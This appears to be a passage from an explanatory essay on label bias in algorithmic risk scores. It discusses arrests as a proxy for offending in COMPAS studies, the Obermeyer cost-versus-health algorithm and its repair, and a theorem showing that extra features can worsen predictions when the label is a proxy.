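Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for every offense, though the gap was small for murder and rape. Much of the gap for the other offenses came from where the crimes took place. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which helped produce a statewide gap of 20 percentage points. Detroit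 had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

Differences like these directly affect risk scores. Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 30% chance of committing a simple assault that police hear about. Their chances of arrest are about 8% and 16% respectively, so a perfect predictor of arrest would rate the person in Nashville as twice as dangerous. It would also greatly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest.

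Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. The data also omit unreported crimes and do not identify wrongful arrests.

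The study supports the claim that arrest is an uneven proxy for violent crime, but it complicates the question of whom the unevenness harms. Jacobs and Wallach write that a score based on arrests can only exacerbate racist policing. But for robbery and assault in these 16 states, arrests undercounted Black offenders more than white ones, though neglect of Black victims may partly explain this.

### Fair on arrests, unfair on offenses

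Even a modest difference between groups in how many reoffenders escape arrest can change whether a risk score is judged fair. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that police made no false arrests and caught every Black defendant who reoffended, so only the white group contains hidden recidivists.

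ProPublica's figures imply that of every 1,000 white defendants, about 390 had a new arrest and 610 did not. COMPAS flagged 204 of the 390 and 143 of the 610. Now suppose that 120 of the 610 did reoffend. The base rate of offending among white defendants is then 51%, the same as among Black defendants. The other rates depend on how many of those 120 people COMPAS had flagged:

| | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
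|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, measured on arrests | 59% | 23% | 48% |
| White defendants, none of the 120 flagged | 59% | 29% | 60% |
| White defendants, 63 of the 120 flagged | 77% | 16% | 48% |
| White defendants, all 120 flagged | 93% | 5% | 36% |
| Black defendants | 63% | 45% | 28% |

If COMPAS flagged hidden recidivists at the same rate as arrested ones, it would have flagged 63 of the 120. Its flags would then be correct for 77% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants it flagged. The score would have approximate predictive parity when measured against arrests but would clearly lack it when measured against offenses.

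Black and white defendants in the table have equal base rates of offending, yet no way of distributing the 120 brings either error rate for white defendants to the level for Black defendants. This counts against a common reading of the impossibility theorems, which treats unequal error rates as a harmless by-product of unequal base rates.

Calibration is just as sensitive to hidden recidivists, people who reoffend without being arrested. COMPAS passes a standard test of calibration on arrests, but Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail on offenses. It would take 30 if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden. Accounting for hidden recidivists can also make a score look better. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest,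 but it could be calibrated for offending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

These figures show only what could be true. The assumption that white offenders escape arrest more often is plausible for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black people for drug offenses more than twice as often. For robbery and assault, arrest rates suggest that white offenders escape arrest less often. ProPublica's label combines all kinds of offenses, so it is unclear even which group's offenses it misses more often.

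### The outcome under a different course of action

A label can mislead even when it is of the right kind and recorded without error. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) illustrates this with a project from 1995. Rich Caruana was on a team that wanted to help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients or treat them as outpatients. He trained a neural network on records of which patients had died. It predicted deaths well, giving a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time.

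Another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, included a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said the likely reason was that hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The rule fit the records, but a hospital that used it for admissions would have given low priority to the patients who needed care most.

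Suppose a hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5% die, though 15% would die under ordinary care. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% die. The hospital's records accurately show death rates of 5% and 10%, so a ranking based on them puts patients with asthma at lower risk. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the rates under ordinary care, 15% and 10%, which reverse that ranking.

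Tal calls this target specification bias, a gap between the outcome decision makers want to predict and what even a perfect label records. Doctors want to know what would happen to different patients under the same care, but records show only what happened under the care each one received. Collecting more data from the same hospital or equalizing error rates between groups would repeat the error. To correct it, someone has to know how the hospital treats asthma, decide what to hold equal, and estimate what would have happened under those conditions.

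Tal models this work on metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed cesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty when they state its accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way. That would be more honest than reporting how often the model matches its labels. But the estimate is much harder to make, because nobody has a theory of how a patient with asthma would have fared at home that is as precise as the theory of how a magnetic field affects a cesium atom.

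### Checking a label against something nobody recorded

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram that covers both arrests and the pneumonia case. Arrows show the influences among the facts available to the model (X), facts that only the human decision maker has (Z), the decision (D), the outcome people care about (Y*) and the recorded proxy (Y). For pneumonia, the important arrow runs from D to Y*, because intensive care prevents deaths. For arrests, it runs from Y* to Y, because police catch some offenders and miss others. Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees, since a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended.

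To use the diagram, a developer needs to know how the training records were produced, including what past decision makers knew and did. The diagram then shows which problems to look for, but not how large they are, and a developer who leaves out an arrow will miss the problem it represents. Guerdan and colleagues restrict the diagram to supervised prediction and leave out reinforcement learning and generative models, so it does not cover most of the systems in which alignment researchers study misspecified rewards.

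A sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong a label would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The calculation with hidden recidivists is an example. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of analysis for many kinds of error. An auditor supplies each person's group, label and prediction, a causal graph, and a limit on how often the label may differ from the true outcome. The auditor can also add assumptions, such as that police made no false arrests. A program then searches for the smallest and largest values that a fairness measure could have given these inputs.

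On the COMPAS data, the program reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand. Fawkes and colleagues also ran it on 14 standard fairness datasets, with models trained to meet various criteria, and found that small errors could make the results meaningless. For a model trained for error-rate balance on Adult, a dataset of US census records, the worst case was the largest violation possible when up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. Predictive parity was the most fragile criterion. Statistical parity was the most robust, which makes sense because it compares the share of people flagged in each group, and that share does not depend on the label.

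A sensitivity analysis gives the worst case, which may be unlikely, and it cannot estimate how wrong the label is. Its result also depends heavily on the assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that errors in the COMPAS labels depended only on a person's race and true outcome, the range of possible false negative rates shrank to a single number. If that assumption is false, the true rate could be different.

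*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a score mainly predicts an outcome it should not, such as race. The test requires scores for a set of people, at least one acceptable proxy for the construct, and a record of the unacceptable outcome for the same people. It first rescales the score into a probability for each outcome separately, then calculates each person's loss on each outcome. The score passes only if there is strong evidence that the losses are larger for the unacceptable outcome.

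Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, as did a version trained to remove information about race. COMPAS failed for age because the test did not show that it predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. It also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

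Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because it can result from too little data. A pass is not enough either, since a score could predict arrest better than race even if arrest is a poor measure of crime.

A further weakness remains after rescaling, because very common and very rare outcomes produce small losses whatever the score. In the law school data, 93% of people are white and half have above-median grades. A score with no information, once rescaled, would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. Its average loss, on the logarithmic scale Coston uses, would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would fail the test for race if grades were the acceptable proxy.

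Other evidence also counts against the original law school model. It ranked a random white student above a random nonwhite student 89% of the time, but ranked a random student with above-median grades above a random student with lower grades only 63% of the time. The failure of the version trained to remove race is much weaker evidence. So is the failure of COMPAS on age, because defendants under 25 are a minority.

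### Whether every measurement uses a proxy

One objection to blaming a model's failure on a proxy is that physical measurements use stand-ins too. No physicist has observed the ideal second, and manufacturers calibrate kitchen scales to a metal weight, not to the physical constants that define the kilogram. If every measurement uses a stand-in, then good models use proxies as well, and the use of a proxy cannot explain why a bad one failed.

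Tal accepts that "proxy" could be used this broadly but thinks doing so would hide a useful distinction. He reserves the word for a label that is a different kind of property from the target, as cost is from illness. Developers can sometimes fix the mismatch by choosing a better label. They cannot fix the pneumonia model that way, because no hospital has a record of how its patients would have fared under care they did not receive.

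The distinction is useful, but it does not always identify a workable remedy. Arrest is a proxy in Tal's narrow sense because it is a different kind of thing from offending, yet courts have no record of offending to use instead.

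## The health risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and a team of nurses who help coordinate their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers buy risk scores to help decide whom to enroll. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. Vendors usually keep their data and calculations private, so outsiders can often document a disparity but not explain it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the inputs, label and scores for one widely used product, along with medical records of the patients' later health.

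They did not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured under contracts that passed some of the financial risk of their care to the hospital.

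The score used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital made patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatic candidates for the program. For patients above the 55th, it sent their primary care doctor information from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

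Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, the criterion that COMPAS's defenders had relied on. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on average spending and then on average health, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Cost in the predicted year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
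| In the top 5% of scores | Cost in the predicted year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost but not for health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol. They calculated from earlier medical studies that the gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

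A test of statistical parity, which compares only selection rates, would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score would have appeared to favor them. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the score had missed. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

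This is the study's best-known result, and it is easy to misread. The abstract describes these patients as receiving additional help, but the figures refer to automatic candidates, many of whom never enrolled. The simulation also used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. That information is not available in advance, so 46.5% measures the size of the gap, and a better score could not be expected to reach it.

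### Why an accurate forecast of cost misled about illness

Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients and cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were held constant.

The bias in the score follows from that difference. Suppose that each chronic condition adds a dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and that a Black patient costs g dollars less than a white patient who is equally ill. If a score is right about average cost for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score have the same average cost. Black patients must then have enough additional illness to make up for the g dollars:

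extra conditions among Black patients at any score = g / a

For example, suppose each condition adds $3,600 to a patient's annual cost, and Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less than equally ill white patients. A predicted cost of $14,400 then corresponds to four conditions for white patients and an average of four and a half for Black patients. A more accurate forecast of cost would not remove the extra half condition. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help either, because the difference is in the label.

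This conflict is separate from the impossibility theorems, which concern different criteria applied to the same outcome. Here the only criterion is calibration, and the score cannot be calibrated for both cost and health unless g is zero.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two kinds of reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients can find it harder to get care even when they have insurance, because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race can also matter directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor took up significantly more preventive care. Consistent with these explanations, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

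The team had presented the work at a fairness conference in January 2019, nine months before the journal article. Their abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), identified the root cause as "the algorithm's objective function itself", meaning the quantity that training optimizes. It distinguished this fault from a mismeasured label, since the cost records were accurate. It attributed the choice of cost to the financial interest that hospitals and insurers have in it, and noted that society also cares about health.

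The journal article puts less emphasis on incentives and more on label choice. It presents cost as a reasonable choice that many developers made and ends with the hopeful claim that label biases are fixable. Mullainathan and Obermeyer later described the general mistake as predicting A while hoping for B. The emphasis affects the remedy, because pointing out a better label may be enough if developers chose cost for convenience, but if their customers wanted a forecast of cost, somebody also has to change what the customers want.

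Convenience was part of the reason for using cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost efficiently summarizes a person's health needs, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

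### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data. They used the same method, left out race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active in the year. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

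| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar, which is a slight overstatement. The patients selected by the health model accounted for about a quarter less of total costs than those selected by the cost model, and for about 40% more of the chronic conditions. Still, the Black share of the selected patients varied much more, nearly doubling from the cost model to the health model.

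The 26.7% is also a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a new label could achieve, because this model used only information available in advance.

### How much the doctors corrected

Optum's main defense was that nobody should use the score alone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth Group called the score "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients and said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

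The hospital's enrollment records allow a partial test. The program enrolled patients in 1.3% of the yearly observations in the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with the patients other rules would have chosen to fill the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
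| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Their figures barely support even that, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). By this count, the enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly chosen patients with similar scores would have been.

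Doctors may not be entirely to blame, because enrollment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous, and the simulations could not account for all of these factors. Still, human review at this hospital did little to make up for the choice of label.

### One hospital and a buyer who wanted savings

Burghard also objected that the study covered a single academic medical center. This is much less of a concern for the score itself, because the manufacturer, after the researchers contacted it, repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The findings about thresholds and doctors still come from one hospital, and other hospitals may use the score differently.

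In a statement carried by Government Technology, UnitedHealth Group also said that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study confirms this. A hospital that bears the financial risk of its patients' care has good reason to want cost forecasts. On this view, the score had the right objective for its buyer, and the researchers judged it by a different one.

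The experiment with three labels weakens this defense because it shows that total cost was a flawed proxy even for savings. Care management programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore focus on avoidable costs. The patients chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of those costs, barely more than the 18.2% for the health model and less than the 21.5% for the avoidable-cost model. Switching to the avoidable-cost label would have served the hospital's financial aim better and raised the Black share of the patients selected from 14.1% to 21.0%.

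A harder objection is that a program with few places should presumably enroll the patients it would help most, who are not necessarily the sickest. Some very ill patients may already have excellent care, while others may have a condition that better coordination cannot improve. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Their own repair keeps this assumption. It also relies on another proxy, the number of chronic conditions, which counts mild and severe illnesses equally and omits any that no doctor has diagnosed.

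To measure benefit directly, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the program, ideally by assigning places at random. The records show each patient under only one course of care, which creates the problem Tal calls target specification bias. There is some reason to think that Black patients would benefit at least as much as equally ill white patients, since they made almost twice as many emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits, a pattern that better coordination might change. But the study did not measure benefit, so its results establish bias with respect to illness and only suggest it with respect to benefit.

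### A cost score without the same gap

Not every score trained on cost shows this bias. Rode and Leida, two employees of the actuarial firm Milliman, which sells competing scores, tested two of the firm's models on people covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people (*Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, 2020). Both models predict medical and drug costs from a year of claims, but they do not use prior costs as an input and make little use of procedures. Rode and Leida matched 135,247 Black beneficiaries with the same number of white beneficiaries of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black beneficiaries averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white beneficiaries averaged 21.7. In the top 3% from the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

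Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out prior cost helped because low past spending could no longer reduce a person's score. Their figures are also consistent with another explanation. In the matched sample, Black beneficiaries cost $978 a month and white beneficiaries $915, although the two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3). The hospital's data had shown lower spending on Black patients at equal illness, but in these Medicare data g seems to be about zero or even negative, so the formula predicts no bias against Black patients whatever the inputs.

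The test therefore doesn't show that leaving out prior cost would repair a score where spending is unequal, although other researchers have since used Obermeyer's data to study when removing inputs helps. The vendor was also testing its own product, and it counted only conditions that appeared in claims. Even so, the test corrects an overly broad reading of the original study. Cost is a misleading label for illness where equally sick people receive unequal spending, which has to be checked in each population.

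### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to repair the model. They kept its data, inputs and training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the cost component of the index, though the researchers did not report a breakdown.

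The usual statistical corrections would have had little to correct, because the score was already calibrated for cost. Fixing it required enough medical knowledge to find a better label, and records that contained that label, which courts do not have for offending.

Obermeyer and Mullainathan also tried relabeling on knee X-rays, in a 2021 paper with three other researchers. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Among 4,172 Americans with knee arthritis or at high risk of it, Black patients reported much more pain than other patients, and differences in grade accounted for only 9% of the gap. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign that the rest of the gap came from factors outside the knee, such as stress.

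The team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, rather than the radiologist's grade. On patients it had not seen in training, its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a physical cause that is visible on an X-ray but missing from the standard grade. If surgeons required severe pain and severe arthritis before replacing a knee, using the network's measure instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

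The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not say which features of the knee it used. They also had no data on whether surgery would help the additional patients.

Image models can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Dartmouth Health described models that used knee X-rays from the same research program to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Knee X-rays don't show what people avoid eating or drinking, so the models must have relied on unrelated patterns in the images. The pain researchers checked for such shortcuts and found no evidence that their network relied on the clinic where a patient had enrolled. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did, even within racial and income groups. These checks make shortcuts less likely but cannot rule them out.

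*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity, which a hospital can use to compare possible labels before it trains a full model. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. For each group of patients with a given label, the method estimates how many examples the autoencoder needs to learn the group's patterns, and expresses the number as a power of two. If the estimates for Black and white patients labeled high-risk differ greatly, the label probably picks out different kinds of patients in each group.

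Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the problem Obermeyer's team had studied, using 1,024 records, half from Black patients and half from white patients. When total cost defined high risk, the groups differed by 0.47, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When chronic conditions defined it, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result, from only 3% of the available data, supports using chronic conditions as the label, as the original study did.

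That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which answer to expect. AEquity can only rank labels that someone has recorded. It also measures only whether a label picks out similar patients in both groups, so a label equally irrelevant to the health of Black and white patients could pass. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly on every label, including chronic conditions.

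### What vendors and regulators did

PBS reported in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* that Optum was working with the researchers on a fix. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum thanked them for confirming that the model predicted cost well, but called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading".

Competitors used the study to distinguish their own products. Arcadia advertised a score that combines a forecast of total cost with forecasts of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. The experiment with three labels gives some reason to expect less bias from such a combination, but the result would depend on how heavily the score weights cost. Milliman's published test of its own scores gives buyers more evidence.

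Members of the original team later reported that organizations throughout the health care system were using biased algorithms. Their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and sets out steps for finding and reducing the bias.

The heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive on October 25, 2019, within days of the article. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York whether or not anyone had intended them. They also correctly identified the mechanism, objecting that relying on past spending favored white patients, who had had better access to care.

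Later rules have been broader or have covered other uses. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services finalized a rule against discrimination through algorithms that health care organizations use in decisions about patients. Gulamali and colleagues also point to guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to use data representative of the intended patients. They warn that the choice of outcome can introduce bias even when the data are diverse. The manufacturer's replication supports this warning, since the bias appeared in a national dataset of 3.7 million people.

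New York returned to the subject in July 2024 with a circular letter to insurers. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the letter requires them to assess AI systems and outside consumer data for unfair discrimination before using them, and to look for a less biased alternative if one group is disproportionately affected. It covers underwriting and pricing, which determine who gets insurance and what it costs, but not the selection of patients for extra care.

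## How better prediction of a proxy can worsen decisions

Developers who cannot change a model's label can still choose its features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that when the label is a proxy, a feature can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the outcome people care about. This result conflicts with the usual advice to include every available feature, on the grounds that useful ones improve the prediction and the fitting procedure will ignore the rest. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School summed up this thinking in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024): "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." The advice is sound if the goal is to predict the label.

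The theorem is the closest result in fairness research to Goodhart's law, because optimizing the proxy harder moves the model further from the goal. This happens without anyone cheating or changing their behavior. The extra feature lets the model fit the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the outcome.

### Equal crime and unequal policing

Suppose police detect 30% of offenses in area A and 10% in area B, and each detected offense leads to one arrest. In both areas, half the people commit offenses at a rate of 4 a year and half at a rate of 1, and these rates stay the same next year. A court has a record of last year's arrests and wants to know who will offend most.

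If events happen independently at an average of m a year, the Poisson distribution gives a chance of e^(−m) that none happens in a given year. The calculation below is for people whom police arrested at least once last year.

1. In area A, people with the high rate average 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 arrests a year, and people with the low rate average 0.3. Their chances of at least one arrest are 1 − e^(−1.2) = 0.699 and 1 − e^(−0.3) = 0.259.
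2. The two types are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the share of high-rate offenders among those arrested is 0.699 / (0.699 + 0.259) = 0.729.
3. Their expected offenses next year are 0.729 × 4 + 0.271 × 1 = 3.19. Police will detect 30% of these, which gives 0.96 expected arrests.
4. In area B, the chances of at least one arrest are 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330 and 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095. The share of high-rate offenders is 0.776, so expected offenses are 3.33 and expected arrests are 0.33.

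A perfect forecast of arrests therefore rates the person in area A as almost three times as risky, though the person in area B will probably commit slightly more offenses. Police in area B miss most offenses, so someone they do arrest has probably committed more of them. The same reversal occurs among people with no arrest last year. With 1,000 people in each area, the groups are:

| Area | Arrested last year | People | Expected arrests next year | Expected offenses next year |
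|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 479 | 0.96 | 3.19 |
| A | No | 521 | 0.56 | 1.87 |
| B | Yes | 212 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| B | No | 788 | 0.23 | 2.28 |

Suppose a crime prevention program has 691 places and fills them with the people who have the highest predicted number of arrests. A model that uses only the arrest record selects the 691 people with an arrest, who average 0.76 arrests and 3.23 offenses in the next year. A model that also uses the area fills every place with people from area A, including 212 with no arrest, and leaves out everyone arrested in area B. The people it selects average more arrests (0.83) but fewer offenses (2.78) in the next year.

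### The theorem

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features a model already uses, and Z the feature that developers might add. The simple model predicts E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy among people with the same X. The complex model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z], written Ŷ below. Theorem 1 compares their mean squared errors on the true outcome:

error of complex model − error of simple model = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

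The first two terms on the right add up to the amount by which Z reduces the squared error on the proxy, and this sum is never negative. It counts against the complex model because adding Z spreads out the predictions for people who have the same X. The extra spread increases the error on Y unless it follows differences in Y, which the covariance measures. If the covariance is zero or negative on average, the complex model is worse on the true outcome whenever the two models differ.

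The proof expands the squared error of a prediction P into E[Y²] + E[P²] − 2E[YP]. E[Y²] is the same for both models. The models also have the same average prediction, so the difference in E[P²] is a difference in variance, which gives the first two terms of the theorem. The difference in E[YP] gives the covariance.

Corollary 1 covers a single feature that enters the complex model as a straight line, so that each unit of Z adds a constant c to the prediction. Dropping Z improves prediction of the true outcome if

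sign of E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = − sign of E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Developers should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the proxy and falls with the truth, or the reverse. They should also drop it if it is uncorrelated with the truth. In the policing example, people in area A have more future arrests but fewer future offenses than people in area B with the same arrest record.

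Opposite signs are sufficient for dropping Z to be better, but not necessary. Let d be the slope that Z would have in a model of the true outcome. A model trained on the proxy uses c instead, so its slope is wrong by c − d, while a model without Z has a slope of zero and is wrong by d. The theorem implies that when c is positive, dropping Z is better whenever d is less than half of c. Unlike the condition on signs, this threshold depends on the units of the proxy and the outcome, which makes it awkward to apply to arrests and offenses.

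Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a population in which past arrests depend on both behavior and the level of policing in a neighborhood. All variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and policing and behavior each have a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests. If neighborhood has no effect on behavior, its covariance given past arrests is 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behavior. By their formulas, the covariance with future behavior becomes positive once neighborhood's effect on behavior exceeds about 0.09, but the simple model remains more accurate until that effect reaches about 0.38, nearly as large as the direct effect of policing on arrests.

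### Independent and systematic error

The usual advice holds if errors in the label are independent of the features. Suppose Y′ = Y + S, where S is an error unrelated to X and Z, such as a random clerical mistake. The best prediction of Y′ is then the best prediction of Y plus the average error, a constant. The slopes c and d are equal, so a feature that improves prediction of the proxy improves prediction of the truth by the same amount.

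A large error can therefore do little harm if it affects everyone equally. If police detected only 10% of offenses in both areas, each person's expected arrests would be a tenth of their expected offenses, so ranking people by either would give the same order. If detection then rose to 30% in area A alone, the records would be more complete but the ranking by expected arrests would be less accurate.

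Yes-or-no labels behave similarly. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) assumes that the proxy has a fixed false positive rate α and a fixed false negative rate β, which do not vary with a person's features and add up to less than 1. In that case

chance of a recorded yes = α + (1 − α − β) × chance of a true yes

The recorded chance rises with the true one, so ranking people by either gives the same order. For example, with α at 2% and β at 40%, true risks of 20% and 50% become 13.6% and 31%. The gap in arrest rates between Memphis and Nashville shows how badly the assumption of fixed rates can fail. That assumption is not always needed, because *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order also stays the same under a broad range of errors whose rates differ from case to case. Systematic error does harm when it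 is uneven enough to change the order.

The same feature can improve or worsen decisions, depending on the label. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) distinguishes label bias from feature bias, which is measurement error in the inputs. Last year's arrests are a biased feature in the example, because an arrest in area A is weaker evidence of frequent offending than an arrest in area B. If the label were offenses, a model given the area would correct for this and predict 3.19 offenses for A and 3.33 for B. With arrests as the label, the same information leads it to predict 0.96 arrests for A and 0.33 for B. The paper treats feature bias as fairly easy to handle when the label is accurate, and calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

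### Felony arrests with simulated offenses

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 cases from a large US county, all involving Black or non-Hispanic white people arrested for a felony between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The simple model used age and the number of previous arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

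The rearrests were real, but no record showed who had offended again, so the researchers simulated the offenses. They based each person's chance of offending on age, previous arrests and a number ρ, which sets how much more or less likely people arrested in heavily policed districts are to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. With ρ at −0.5, a 30-year-old with two previous arrests has a 31% chance of offending if arrested in a heavily policed district and a 43% chance otherwise.

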